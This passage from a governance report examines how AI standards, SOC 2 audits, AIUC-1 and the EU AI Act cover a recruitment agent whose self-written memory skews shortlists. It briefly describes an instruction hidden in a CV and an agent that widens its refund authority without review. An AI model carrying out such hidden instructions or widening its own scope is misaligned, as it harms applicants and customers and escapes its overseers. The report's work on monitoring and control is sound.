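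Measure 2.4, on monitoring in production, covers the behaviour of a system and its components only as the organisation identified them under Map. If the company mapped the recruitment agent as a language model connected to an applicant database, it could monitor both and never examine the agent's memory. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, depends on Map in the same way.

Measure 3.1 depends less on foresight. It calls for people and methods to identify and track risks regularly, including unanticipated and emergent ones, using evidence such as how the system performs in actual use. It does not require a "significant change" to happen first. Of the provisions in the two documents, it best describes what the company needed to do in the spring, but it does not specify how often to look for risks or which measurements would reveal an unanticipated one.

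Three subcategories deal with suppliers. Govern 6.1 covers policies on third-party risks, Govern 6.2 covers contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems, and Manage 3.1 covers regular monitoring of what third parties provide. The company could use them to justify asking the vendor for information about the memory, but they do not oblige the vendor to provide it.

Under Manage 2.4, an organisation should have assigned people and working mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. Switching off an ordinary program is usually enough to contain the problem, but the recruitment agent will still have the same memory entries when somebody switches it on again. The company would need a way to disable the memory separately, which the framework does not mention.

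Manage 4.1 covers plans for after deployment, including user feedback, ways to appeal and override decisions, incident response, recovery and change management. It does not define a change, so a company could apply change management to every vendor update but to none of the changes the agent makes to itself.

### What NIST has published on agents

NIST promised research and guidelines when it launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST's earlier request for information on agent security covered change management, monitoring and logging. Pillsbury also notes that NIST's work often influences procurement, though it is not binding. NIST's web page *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) also describes security evaluations intended to help consumers compare agents.

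Much of the work so far concerns identity. In February, NIST invited comments on how organisations should identify agents and what information each identity should carry, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on agent identity and authorization.

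A reliable identity would let the company prove that the agent, not a recruiter, rejected a particular applicant, but it would not show what the agent remembered at the time. The same credential could remain valid from January to June while the agent's behaviour changed. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes the part of the identity project that comes closest to covering memory, a proposal to track the provenance of user prompts and data sources. That could link the February entry to the manager's remarks, if the tracking continued after the agent rewrote them.

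NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses. This project began in 2025, before the Initiative. As of early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. The only overlay with an outline to download was for predictive AI. (A September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which explains the title. Older documents, including the risk management framework, keep their names.)

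The overlays are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. They would be relevant if an applicant planted an instruction in a CV, because that would compromise the memory's integrity. They are less suited to the February entry, which nobody stole, tampered with or made unavailable. The agent stored an honest remark and applied it too widely, and even a finished security overlay might not address that error.

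In the autumn, NIST, NSA and CISA also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), also published that autumn, announced a report that lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and remedies for those attacks, with comments open until 18 December.

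The launch announcement, the Initiative's page, the overlay project's page and the November bulletins don't mention memory. At the end of 2026, a buyer can cite NIST's work on agent identity and security, but has no NIST control written for an agent whose memory changes after approval.

### Applying the provisions to the June result

Many of these provisions could have exposed the gap, depending on how the company had chosen to carry them out:

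| Provision | A version that could expose the problem | A version that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 8.1, unintended changes | Staff investigate changes in the agent's rankings | Staff review software releases, of which there were none |
| ISO 8.2, repeated risk assessment | The company reassesses after a set number of memory entries | The company reassesses every January |
| ISO A.6.2.6 and NIST Measure 2.4, monitoring | Monthly shortlisting rates for each group | Uptime, speed and managers' satisfaction |
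| ISO A.7.5, data provenance | Each memory entry has a recorded source | Only CVs and job descriptions have one |
| NIST Measure 2.11, fairness | The company repeats January's test on live applications | The company files January's test report |
| NIST Manage 4.1, change management | Memory changes go through review | Only the vendor's updates do |

Monitoring by group is the measure most likely to have caught the problem, because it works whatever the cause. The other measures mainly help explain the gap, or work only if somebody already suspected the memory. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company could have made such monitoring binding on itself. Clause 6.2 requires measurable objectives where practicable, and Annex B suggests fairness as one. If the company had set a limit on the difference between groups, clause 9.1 would have governed how it measured the difference, and exceeding the limit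 would have been a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement). Clause 10.2 would then have required the company to correct the problem and determine its cause.

Without such a limit, the June gap may not count as a nonconformity at all. The company might have fulfilled every requirement it had set for itself, and an auditor could sign off the system accordingly. (Anti-discrimination law would still apply, and the standard does require organisations to take legal requirements into account.)

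The limit is also hard to choose. Suppose the company investigated whenever the second group's shortlisting rate fell below four-fifths of the first group's. June's figure was three-fifths, so the rule would have triggered an investigation. But with 200 applicants in each group and a true rate of 20% for both, chance alone would trigger one in roughly one month in eight. A looser limit would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect real drift.

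### Should a general standard mention memory?

Both documents are meant to be general, and there is a case for this. A standard that named every component of every AI system would be out of date before most organisations had adopted it, and the same management system has to work for a medical scanner and a chatbot. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to identify risks from their own circumstances and to add controls where Annex A falls short. An organisation that knows its agent's memory can skew a shortlist but leaves this out of its risk assessment has not applied the standard properly.

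A-LIGN's *AI Agents Are Running in Your Business* takes this view. The company assesses organisations for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it has a commercial interest in finding the standard sufficient, but its proposals are practical. It recommends recording an agent's normal behaviour and setting thresholds for human review, which fits clause 9. It also recommends classifying changes as minor or material, which fits clause 8. It acknowledges that most certified organisations would still need to extend their systems to cover agents.

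A-LIGN's examples show how easily that extension can miss changes to memory. Its material changes include connecting a new data source or giving the agent access to another system, and its minor ones include small changes of wording. People make all of these changes deliberately. A sentence the agent writes to its own memory might look like a minor change of wording, yet it can alter who gets an interview. A-LIGN's behavioural thresholds would be the better safeguard here if they included shortlisting rates by group.

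The defence is right about what a well-informed organisation can do under a general standard, but it is less help to a buyer, who sees only the certificate. A vendor that assessed memory as a risk and added controls for reviewing entries can hold the same certificate as one that never considered it. The buyer can tell them apart only by reading the scope, the statement of applicability and the current risk assessment. Since the standard requires organisations to share their list of necessary controls with interested parties only "as appropriate", a buyer should ask for these documents before signing the contract.

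## What can a SOC 2 report or an agent certificate tell a buyer?

A buyer can learn more from a SOC 2 report than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The fuller version, a Type 2 report, lists each control, how the auditor tested it and the result. If the recruitment vendor's report lists no control over memory entries, even a favourable opinion from the auditor gives the buyer no assurance about them.

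### How the examination works

The auditor compares the vendor's controls with the trust services criteria, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes. The current version has 61 criteria, according to *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide from the compliance software company Secureframe. Thirty-three of them cover security, the only compulsory category. If the vendor leaves out the processing integrity category, the auditor has no reason to check whether the agent ranks applicants correctly.

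Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", which describe what a suitable control might do. A vendor does not have to address them all. The vendor and the auditor judge whether the controls materially meet the criterion, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*.

In a SOC 2 examination, the vendor's management describes the system, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and tests the controls it lists. Suppose the vendor describes a language model, an applicant database and "customer data", and counts the agent's memory as customer data. The auditor would probably check who can read the memory and whether the vendor backs it up, but not how its entries affect which applicants the agent shortlists.

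Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* summarises the two types of report. Type 1 covers the design of the controls at one date, and Type 2 covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A Type 2 auditor checks the controls throughout that period, but not whether the agent's behaviour changes between January and June. A Type 2 report could correctly confirm that the vendor restricted access to the memory every day, even if the gap between the two groups of applicants grew over that time.

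Auditors rarely check every instance of a control. They ask the vendor for a list, such as all the changes made in the period, and inspect a sample from it, so the result is reliable only if the list is complete and accurate.

If the vendor rents its language model and database from other companies, the report can also leave out those companies' controls. The vendor may also assume in the report that customers run certain controls themselves. The recruitment vendor, for example, might state that customers review the agent's stored preferences. If the product has no screen that shows those preferences, customers cannot review them, and a problem that the vendor counts as covered has no safeguard.

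SOC 2 audits also vary in quality, so a buyer should check which firm signed the report. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a plan for AICPA staff, starting on 1 June, to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms that perform SOC 2 work and contact the reviewers early. The reviewers' materials include an article on how promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten SOC 2's credibility.

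### What the criteria cover

None of the main SOC 2 criteria is specific to memory, but several apply to it. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists them by number, and the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) gives their wording.

| Criteria | What an auditor could test | Would it have caught the February entry? |
|---|---|---|
| CC6, access | Who can write to the memory, and whether customers' entries stay separate | No, because the manager and the agent both had permission |
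| CC7.1 and CC7.2, detection | Whether staff receive alerts about unusual entries | Unlikely, because the entry looked ordinary |
| CC7.3 to CC7.5, incidents | Whether staff can isolate a bad memory and restore a good one | Only after somebody had noticed a problem |
| CC8.1, change management | Whether anyone approved the entry | It depends on what counts as a change |
| CC9.2, vendors | How the vendor checks its model and database suppliers | No |
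| Processing integrity | Whether the agent's output meets its specification | Only if the specification covered fair ranking |
| Confidentiality, disposal | Whether deleted entries also disappear from backups | No |

The access criteria are most useful against outsiders and against leaks between customers, but even there they don't clearly cover an instruction hidden in a CV. CC6.8 covers malicious software, whereas the harmful part of the CV is text, in a document the applicant submitted through the proper channel.

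CC7.2 requires monitoring for anomalies that indicate errors as well as attacks, so an auditor could reasonably apply it to drift in the shortlists. The vendor still chooses what to monitor. Most of the criteria also refer to the vendor's own objectives, which matters most for processing integrity. If the vendor's specification says that the agent ranks candidates according to managers' preferences, the June agent was meeting that specification.

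The company that supplies the language model can revise it without notice, as the risk software company Kovrr points out in *Change Control for AI* (2026). The revised model could then produce different shortlists from the same 900 entries. Under CC9.2, the vendor criterion, an auditor can ask how the recruitment vendor would learn of such a revision.

As evidence of disposal, a vendor can show the auditor a deletion record for the February entry while the agent still applies a general rule derived from that entry.

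### Is a memory write a change?

CC8.1, which *SOC 2 Academy* (Kirkpatrick, 2019) quotes in full, requires a vendor to authorise, document, test and approve "changes to infrastructure, data, software, and procedures to meet its objectives". Because the criterion includes data, each of the 900 entries arguably needed approval.

Verisign's *DNSSEC SOC3 Root Zone*, a report on the security of part of the internet's address system, uses definitions based on the AICPA's that support this reading. They define data to include files, databases, tables and any output that a system uses. The agent's memory is a database of its own output, so it easily fits this definition. The definitions also include automated procedures as part of a system, which may be the stronger argument. If the agent learns to check employment dates before skills, it has changed a procedure in the plain sense of the word.

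Two points of focus strengthen the case. One, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, calls for a process to approve system changes "prior to implementation". The other, described in Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, is that duties should be separated so that nobody approves or tests their own work. The recruitment agent wrote, accepted and used the February entry with no person involved at any stage.

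But nearly every business system changes data all day. If CC8.1 covered every write, a payroll clerk would need a change ticket for each new salary, and hardly any company could pass an audit. A more practical reading applies "data" to events such as moving records to a new database or correcting live records by hand, and leaves routine entries to the criteria on access and processing integrity. On this reading, the vendor made one change, which it tested and approved, when it released the memory feature, and everything the agent has written since is part of how that feature was designed to work.

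The payroll comparison holds for entries that only fill in a detail, such as the analyst team's location, but not for the February entry. Under the most sensible reading of CC8.1, an entry is a change if it can alter how the agent decides, whatever kind of file it is in. The AICPA has not settled the question, so a vendor and its auditor can choose the narrower reading and still produce a valid report.

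Even under the broader reading, the vendor could approve entries about locations and interview times in advance as a class, without a ticket for each one, as IT departments already do for some routine, low-risk changes. The vendor could then make the agent hold any entry that states a reason for accepting or rejecting people until a person has looked at it. Approving all 900 entries individually would take 30 hours at two minutes each, and the reviewer would soon stop reading carefully.

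This would be an improvement, but it would not catch everything. Software would have to sort the entries, and it would sometimes mistake a criterion for a fact. A human reviewer might also have approved the February entry because it accurately recorded the manager's preference for continuous employment. The reviewer would have needed to see that the agent could apply the entry to other managers' vacancies. CC8.1 also applies to the vendor, but the entries come from the customer's managers, and the vendor may list approving the entries among the controls it expects customers to run.

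### What a sample of change tickets would miss

Suppose the auditor asks the recruitment vendor for every change between January and June. The vendor exports its tickets, which cover server patches and a database upgrade. The auditor picks 25, finds that somebody tested and approved each one, and reports no exceptions. The export included none of the 900 memory entries, so a larger sample would have missed them too.

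Kovrr points out that change management assumes "discrete events somebody initiated", yet adding a document to a store that a model searches can change the model's output without any deployment. Kovrr argues that a missing change record is an audit finding even if nothing went wrong. But an auditor looks for that record only after learning that the behaviour changed, and a list of server patches wouldn't show that.

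Putting the entries on the list would be of limited help. If nine of the 900 were as troublesome as the February entry, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them only about 22% of the time. When it did, the auditor would check whether somebody had approved the entry, which is weak evidence of how it affected applicants.

### Examining an agent like any other system

Auditors and the companies that serve them mostly think the existing criteria are enough. Grimm (2026), writing for the compliance software company Vanta in *Your auditor is about to ask about AI agents*, says auditors treat an agent "like any other system that can introduce risk". Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* also puts AI risks inside the current framework. The audit firm Schellman offered its own approach while waiting for concrete requirements from the AICPA.

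A good argument for this position is that auditors already know how to examine an agent's accounts, permissions, logs and suppliers. They have long examined software without verifying each result it produces. A separate set of criteria for every new technology would also make reports harder to compare.

Auditors can give reasonable assurance on "the controls around the AI" but not on its output, according to April 2026 guidance from the audit firm Linford & Co, quoted by the reference site State of AI. The site adds that on bias, auditors examine whether the vendor ran tests, not whether the results were fair. This limit matters little to a buyer of ordinary software, because good controls over releases largely determine what the program does. But the recruitment agent's controls could all work from January to June while its output changed.

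One of Grimm's own examples shows the difficulty. An agent starts by recommending refunds, then approves small ones automatically, and eventually widens its scope without a formal review. Grimm recommends continuous monitoring, with alerts for anomalies and visibility into how systems change over time. This is good advice, and a vendor that followed it might well notice the June gap. But it comes from a company that sells monitoring software, and a vendor can pass a SOC 2 examination while monitoring only for intruders and outages.

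### The AICPA's proposed criteria

The AICPA issued two relevant documents in October 2026. One is a practice aid on AI for auditors of financial statements, described in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). The aid covers how companies use AI in financial reporting and how auditors use it in their own work, so it has little bearing on a recruitment agent.

The other is a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists its new points of focus as AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from or uses), training data and automated decisions. Persistent memory is not on the list. Model monitoring could miss the February entry because the model stayed the same. Controls against data poisoning could also miss it, because they are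 aimed mainly at attackers and the manager's remark was honest.

According to Fitzgerald's guide, the draft reduces the 61 criteria to 50, and one analysis the guide cites found AI language in 17 of them. Change management grows from one criterion to three, and a new criterion covers data disposal. The draft also adds material on outside components, including AI models, which should make it harder for a vendor to leave its model supplier unexamined. The AI material consists of points of focus, so a vendor would not have to address each item. Guidance on applying the criteria to AI is still in preparation, according to the draft.

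Fitzgerald describes the expanded change criteria as covering "systems, infrastructure, and software", without mentioning data. If the final text also omits data, the argument that a memory entry is a change will have to rest on procedures alone. Anyone who wants the AICPA to settle this can comment until 15 January 2027. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that the AICPA is also consulting on the criteria for management's description of the system. A requirement to describe what an agent stores and what those entries can influence would fit there.

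The new criteria would apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors could adopt them earlier. Buyers will therefore mostly see reports under the current criteria for at least another year. The draft also moves change management to CC7 and uses CC8.1 for vendor management, so a contract that cites "CC8.1" should specify the version of the criteria.

### AIUC-1, a standard for agents

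AIUC-1 is a standard written specifically for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, audits and insurance for them. Certification combines an audit of the vendor's controls with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent fail. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. The British standards body BSI now audits the operational controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation.

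The testing goes further than anything in SOC 2. Six of the requirements call for quarterly tests by outside testers, according to the compliance software company Aguardic. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, invented facts, tool use, and customer-defined risks. A recruitment company could ask the vendor to include unequal shortlisting among those risks, and would then have evidence about the agent's behavior as well as the controls around it.

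Quarterly tests also suit a changing agent better than an annual audit, though the recruitment agent would still write about 500 entries between tests. Which memory the testers use matters more. If the vendor gives them a new account with no stored memory, the certificate is not evidence about an agent that a customer has used since January.

The standard's logging requirement is specific but does not mention memory. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces the requirement, E015, which is mandatory and has a twelve-month review cycle. It mainly requires records of inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata, in enough detail to investigate incidents and explain the system's behaviour. An auditor could argue that a retrieved memory entry is an input, because it is part of the text the model receives. But the typical evidence it lists is screenshots of configuration settings and sample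 log entries, which a vendor could supply while recording only the CV and the final shortlist.

Protection against tampering is optional under AIUC-1's logging rule, E015. The rule's text lists it as supplemental, so a vendor's controls "may include" it but don't have to. Two certified vendors can therefore offer very different evidence after an incident. The protection may look stronger in AIUC-1's *Accountability*, an unofficial summary page, which includes "tamper-evident storage" in its one-line account of the rule.

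For updates, the summary describes requirement E004 as a policy on who approves changes and code signing for production deployments. Code signing proves that the software a vendor is running is the software it approved. It would have confirmed that the recruitment agent's code was the same in June as in January. Whether a memory entry needs approval depends on how the vendor's policy defines a change, and CC8.1 has the same problem.

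Many of the organisations that promote AIUC-1 stand to gain from it. The software documentation site arc42 cautions on its *AIUC-1* page that the standard is a commercial initiative from a single small company. Audit firms earn fees from certification. KPMG had one of its own agents certified and joined the consortium that helps shape the standard, and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" with the firm. Insurance may partly correct for this, because a company that shares the losses has a reason to want tests that find real faults. That incentive is weaker if AIUC earns most of its money from issuing certificates.

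The AICPA has also partnered with AIUC. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations call their joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The combination makes sense because SOC 2 examines controls and AIUC-1 tests behaviour. A buyer should still ask which agent, tools and model version the examination covered, what the latest quarterly tests found, and how full the agent's memory was at the time.

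A standard can cover memory directly. Criterion AGT.6.4 in the *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for evaluating how agents interact with memory, including how well they update what they store and whether they retrieve it accurately. The February entry could still pass both checks, because the agent recorded a real preference and retrieved it word for word in May, though for a manager who had never expressed it.

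## What must a deployer do under the EU AI Act?

From 2 December 2027, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an employer that uses a high-risk AI agent in the EU to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it, keep its logs, and tell workers and applicants about it. The official text is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article does not mention memory, and it limits several of these duties to what the provider's instructions cover or what the deployer controls. The company in the example could therefore have many duties or few regarding the agent's 900 memory entries, depending on how the vendor built and documented the product.

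### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, though it calls its views "only preliminary". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked the Commission for clarification, warning that the definition of an AI system may not capture agents' autonomous actions. This doubt hardly affects the recruitment agent, because the definition expressly includes software that infers from its input how to produce recommendations or decisions.

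Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk purposes, and point 4(a) covers recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission treats a tool that ranks candidates by comparing CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it. The Commission also lists as high-risk a background check that flags unexplained employment gaps, which is close to what the recruitment agent began doing after February.

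A vendor can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if its system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Interview-scheduling software qualifies. The exemption never covers software that profiles people, and a vendor cannot obtain it just by requiring a recruiter to confirm each decision. Under the draft, a system exempted for detecting patterns also must not use criteria inferred from past decisions to propose new assessments. The recruitment agent did this when it inferred a preference for continuous employment from four rejections and a compliment.

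The vendor also could not present the memory as a separate, harmless filing component. Under the draft, agents are assessed as a whole where their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The draft allows for "genuinely separable" parts, but a memory that influences the ranking is not separable in this sense.

Under the European Commission's draft, the intended purposes of a general-purpose product depend on everything the provider publishes about it. If a vendor sells an office agent as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude recruitment, recruitment counts as an intended purpose. Forbidding that use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the agent sorting CVs.

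This approach works less well when memory changes what an agent does. Suppose a company buys an agent only to schedule interviews, and the agent remembers that one manager liked candidates from a particular employer. It starts offering similar candidates the earliest slots, and the manager usually fills the post before seeing the rest. The agent now influences who gets hired, but its intended purpose is the same as when the vendor classified it. (A deployer that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties, but here nobody decided to change anything.)

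The European Commission does not seem to have published the final guidelines by early December 2026. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still describes them as a draft, with a consultation that ran until 23 July. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, from the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has said it will adopt the final text by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans separate guidance on the duties of providers and deployers, which would be a better place to deal with memory.

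### Instructions and human oversight

Article 26 requires the company to use the agent according to the provider's instructions. Article 13 requires the provider to write these instructions and cover the system's purpose, its limits, the oversight it needs, and any changes to the system or its performance that the provider determined in advance. Under that last item, the provider could explain what the agent stores, for how long, and which decisions the entries can affect. But it could also read "changes" as meaning only software updates and leave memory out, and the company could then follow the instructions without anyone looking at the 900 entries.

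Detailed instructions can add to the company's legal duties. If they tell customers to review stored preferences every month, the company must do so. Before buying the agent, it should check that its recruiters have time for the review and that the product lets them do it.

The deployer must ensure that the people who oversee the agent have the competence, training, authority and support to do so. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer), override the system's output and stop it. Article 14 does not expressly require that overseers be able to see the agent's memory. But an overseer who cannot see which entries influenced a ranking has little chance of explaining it, so there is a good argument that the design duty includes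 making those entries visible for this kind of agent.

Recruiters also need to review applicants the agent rejected. In June it rejected 176 applicants from the second group. If 16 of them would have made the shortlist in January, a random sample of 20 of these 176 would include about two of the 16 on average. A recruiter who reads such a sample each month has some chance of noticing the problem.

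An organisation chart is weak evidence of any of this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, how they escalate a problem, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. For the recruitment agent, the record should also show whether the reviewer may correct or disable a memory entry. Without that authority, a reviewer who found the February preference could only override its effects one applicant at a time.

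### Is a remembered preference "input data"?

To the extent that deployers control input data, they must ensure it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* includes a definition of input data, which covers data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system that the system uses to produce an output.

The manager's remarks in February clearly fit that definition. The memory entry the agent wrote afterwards is harder to classify. A vendor could argue that it is an internal part of the system, because the agent produced it and nobody provided it from outside. But in May the memory software gives the entry to the model along with the CVs, and the model ranks candidates on the basis of both.

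Another part of the Act supports treating the entry as input. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs end up "influencing input for future operations". If a system's output can become input to its later work, so can a note that an agent wrote to itself. The argument is not conclusive, because a vendor might deny that an agent with a frozen model "continues to learn", and no court has ruled on the point. Treating the entry as input is still the better reading, since the alternative would exempt data from the duty merely because the agent had paraphrased it.

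Even on that reading, the duty applies only if the company also controls the entry. If recruiters can view, edit and delete entries, the company clearly has that control. If the vendor's product hides entries, the company controls only what its managers tell the agent. A product that gives customers less access to memory therefore gives them a narrower legal duty, which is an odd incentive. The company can still tell managers not to give the agent reasons that would be unlawful or irrelevant in a job advertisement.

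Relevance is fairly easy to judge. The February entry was relevant to one manager's analyst posts but not to another manager's vacancy in May. Representativeness makes little sense for a single preference, but it could apply to the memory as a whole. If 700 of the 900 entries came from three managers, the agent would be applying a detailed record of how three people hire to everyone's vacancies.

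### Monitoring and suspending use

The company must monitor the agent "on the basis of the instructions for use". This requirement is too narrow if the instructions mention only uptime and error messages. Tracking shortlisting rates by group would have revealed the June gap, but Article 26 does not specify that measure or any other.

To calculate those rates, the company must know which group each applicant belongs to. This may be simple for age or sex, but data protection law gives special protection to ethnicity, health and some other characteristics, and many employers avoid recording them. The recitals of the 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), state that deployers' actions can cause bias, and extend to deployers a legal basis for using specially protected data to detect and correct it. Deployers may rely on this basis only exceptionally,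 where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

Article 26 also requires the company to act if it has "reason to consider" that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and it must suspend use of the system. A serious incident requires further reports. Discrimination in hiring affects a fundamental right, and the words "reason to consider" and "may" suggest that the company cannot wait for proof of it.

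It is hard to decide when a statistical warning is reason enough to suspend the agent. With a four-fifths limit on the second group's shortlisting rate, the company would get a false alarm in roughly one month in eight. Each suspension would leave recruiters to screen 400 applications themselves, which would take 33 hours at five minutes each. A workable approach is to investigate every alarm immediately and suspend use unless there is a good innocent explanation, such as a change in the job descriptions. June's gap was large enough that the company would need to find such an explanation quickly.

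The text requires the company to suspend "the use of that system" and does not provide for partial suspension, such as disabling the memory and continuing to use the agent. Without its memory, the agent might well behave as it did in January, but the company would have to test that before relying on it. The company should also keep the memory entries, because the authority may ask what caused the gap and Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate.

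The vendor also needs to hear about such problems, because providers must run a system for monitoring their products after release, and a vendor that cannot see its customers' memory stores depends heavily on their reports. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. If that template does not cover memory, vendors will have only three months to work out their own approach before the duties begin.

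### Who keeps the logs of a hosted agent?

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications (unplanned changes that may require a new assessment), support the provider's monitoring after release, and let deployers monitor the system. The Act lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the input data that led to a match, only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. For systems used in recruitment, it requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".

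A narrow reading of the logging requirement, under which a vendor logs only each CV and the resulting shortlist, would be hard to reconcile with the purposes in Article 12. If a memory entry can make a recruitment agent discriminate, then writing the entry and later retrieving it are both events relevant to identifying a risk. This applies even if the vendor planned the memory feature and tested it before release.

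Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, but only those "under their control". They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for an agent with memory. If the agent wrote a memory entry on 3 February and the company deleted the log of that event on 3 August, the entry could still influence a shortlist in December. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose gives the company a reason to keep the log for as long as the entry remains in use.

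A hosted agent's logs are normally stored on the vendor's servers. The Act also requires the provider to keep logs that are under its control, according to the copy of the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The vendor and the company could both have control, for instance if the vendor stores the logs and the company can export or delete them. A company that can export the logs would find it hard to argue that it has no control over them.

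If only the vendor controls the logs, Article 26 does not give the deployer an explicit right to a copy. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions for use, where relevant, to describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs. The exact text that the model received, including the retrieved entries, might exist only in the records of a separate model supplier. If neither the vendor nor the deployer controls those records, neither has a clear duty to keep them.

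The IAPP says most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A company can test this by asking for the records behind one shortlist from five months ago.

### Telling workers and applicants

Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it. Those workers clearly include employees who apply for internal vacancies. It is less clear whether they include hiring managers, because the agent does not assess them. But the agent stores what managers say and may apply it under a colleague's name, so the company would do well to tell them too. A manager who knows that a passing remark could affect someone else's vacancy might phrase it more carefully or not make it.

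Outside applicants have a separate right to know that they are subject to the system. In both cases, the company can comply by giving a short notice in January. Article 26 does not require the company to describe the memory or to update the notice as entries accumulate.

Article 86 also lets people significantly affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Suppose an applicant with a career break asks why the company rejected them in June. If the company cannot tell whether the agent retrieved the February preference, it may unknowingly give a wrong answer.

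### What applies before December 2027

None of the duties in Article 26 binds the company yet. They would have applied to recruitment from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the July amendment postponed most of the high-risk rules. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, and slow preparations by national authorities were another. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the other dates:

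| Applies from | Rules | Relevance to the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices and AI literacy | The company must not use it for banned purposes such as emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models | The duties fall on the supplier of the underlying model |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules | People must know they are dealing with AI if it chats with them |
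| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III | Article 26 applies |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | None |

The amendment also softened the AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, where before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. A short course on how agents store and reuse remarks would be a sensible measure for hiring managers, though the Act does not require one.

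Deployers of agents outside the high-risk class will have few additional duties even after 2027. An agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds usually has to meet the transparency rules, and its deployer must avoid the prohibited practices. Article 26 does not require that deployer to monitor the agent, assign someone to oversee it or keep logs. The customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation, whose safety collapsed after 60 rounds, would probably fall into this group. Data protection and consumer law would still apply to a real agent of this kind.

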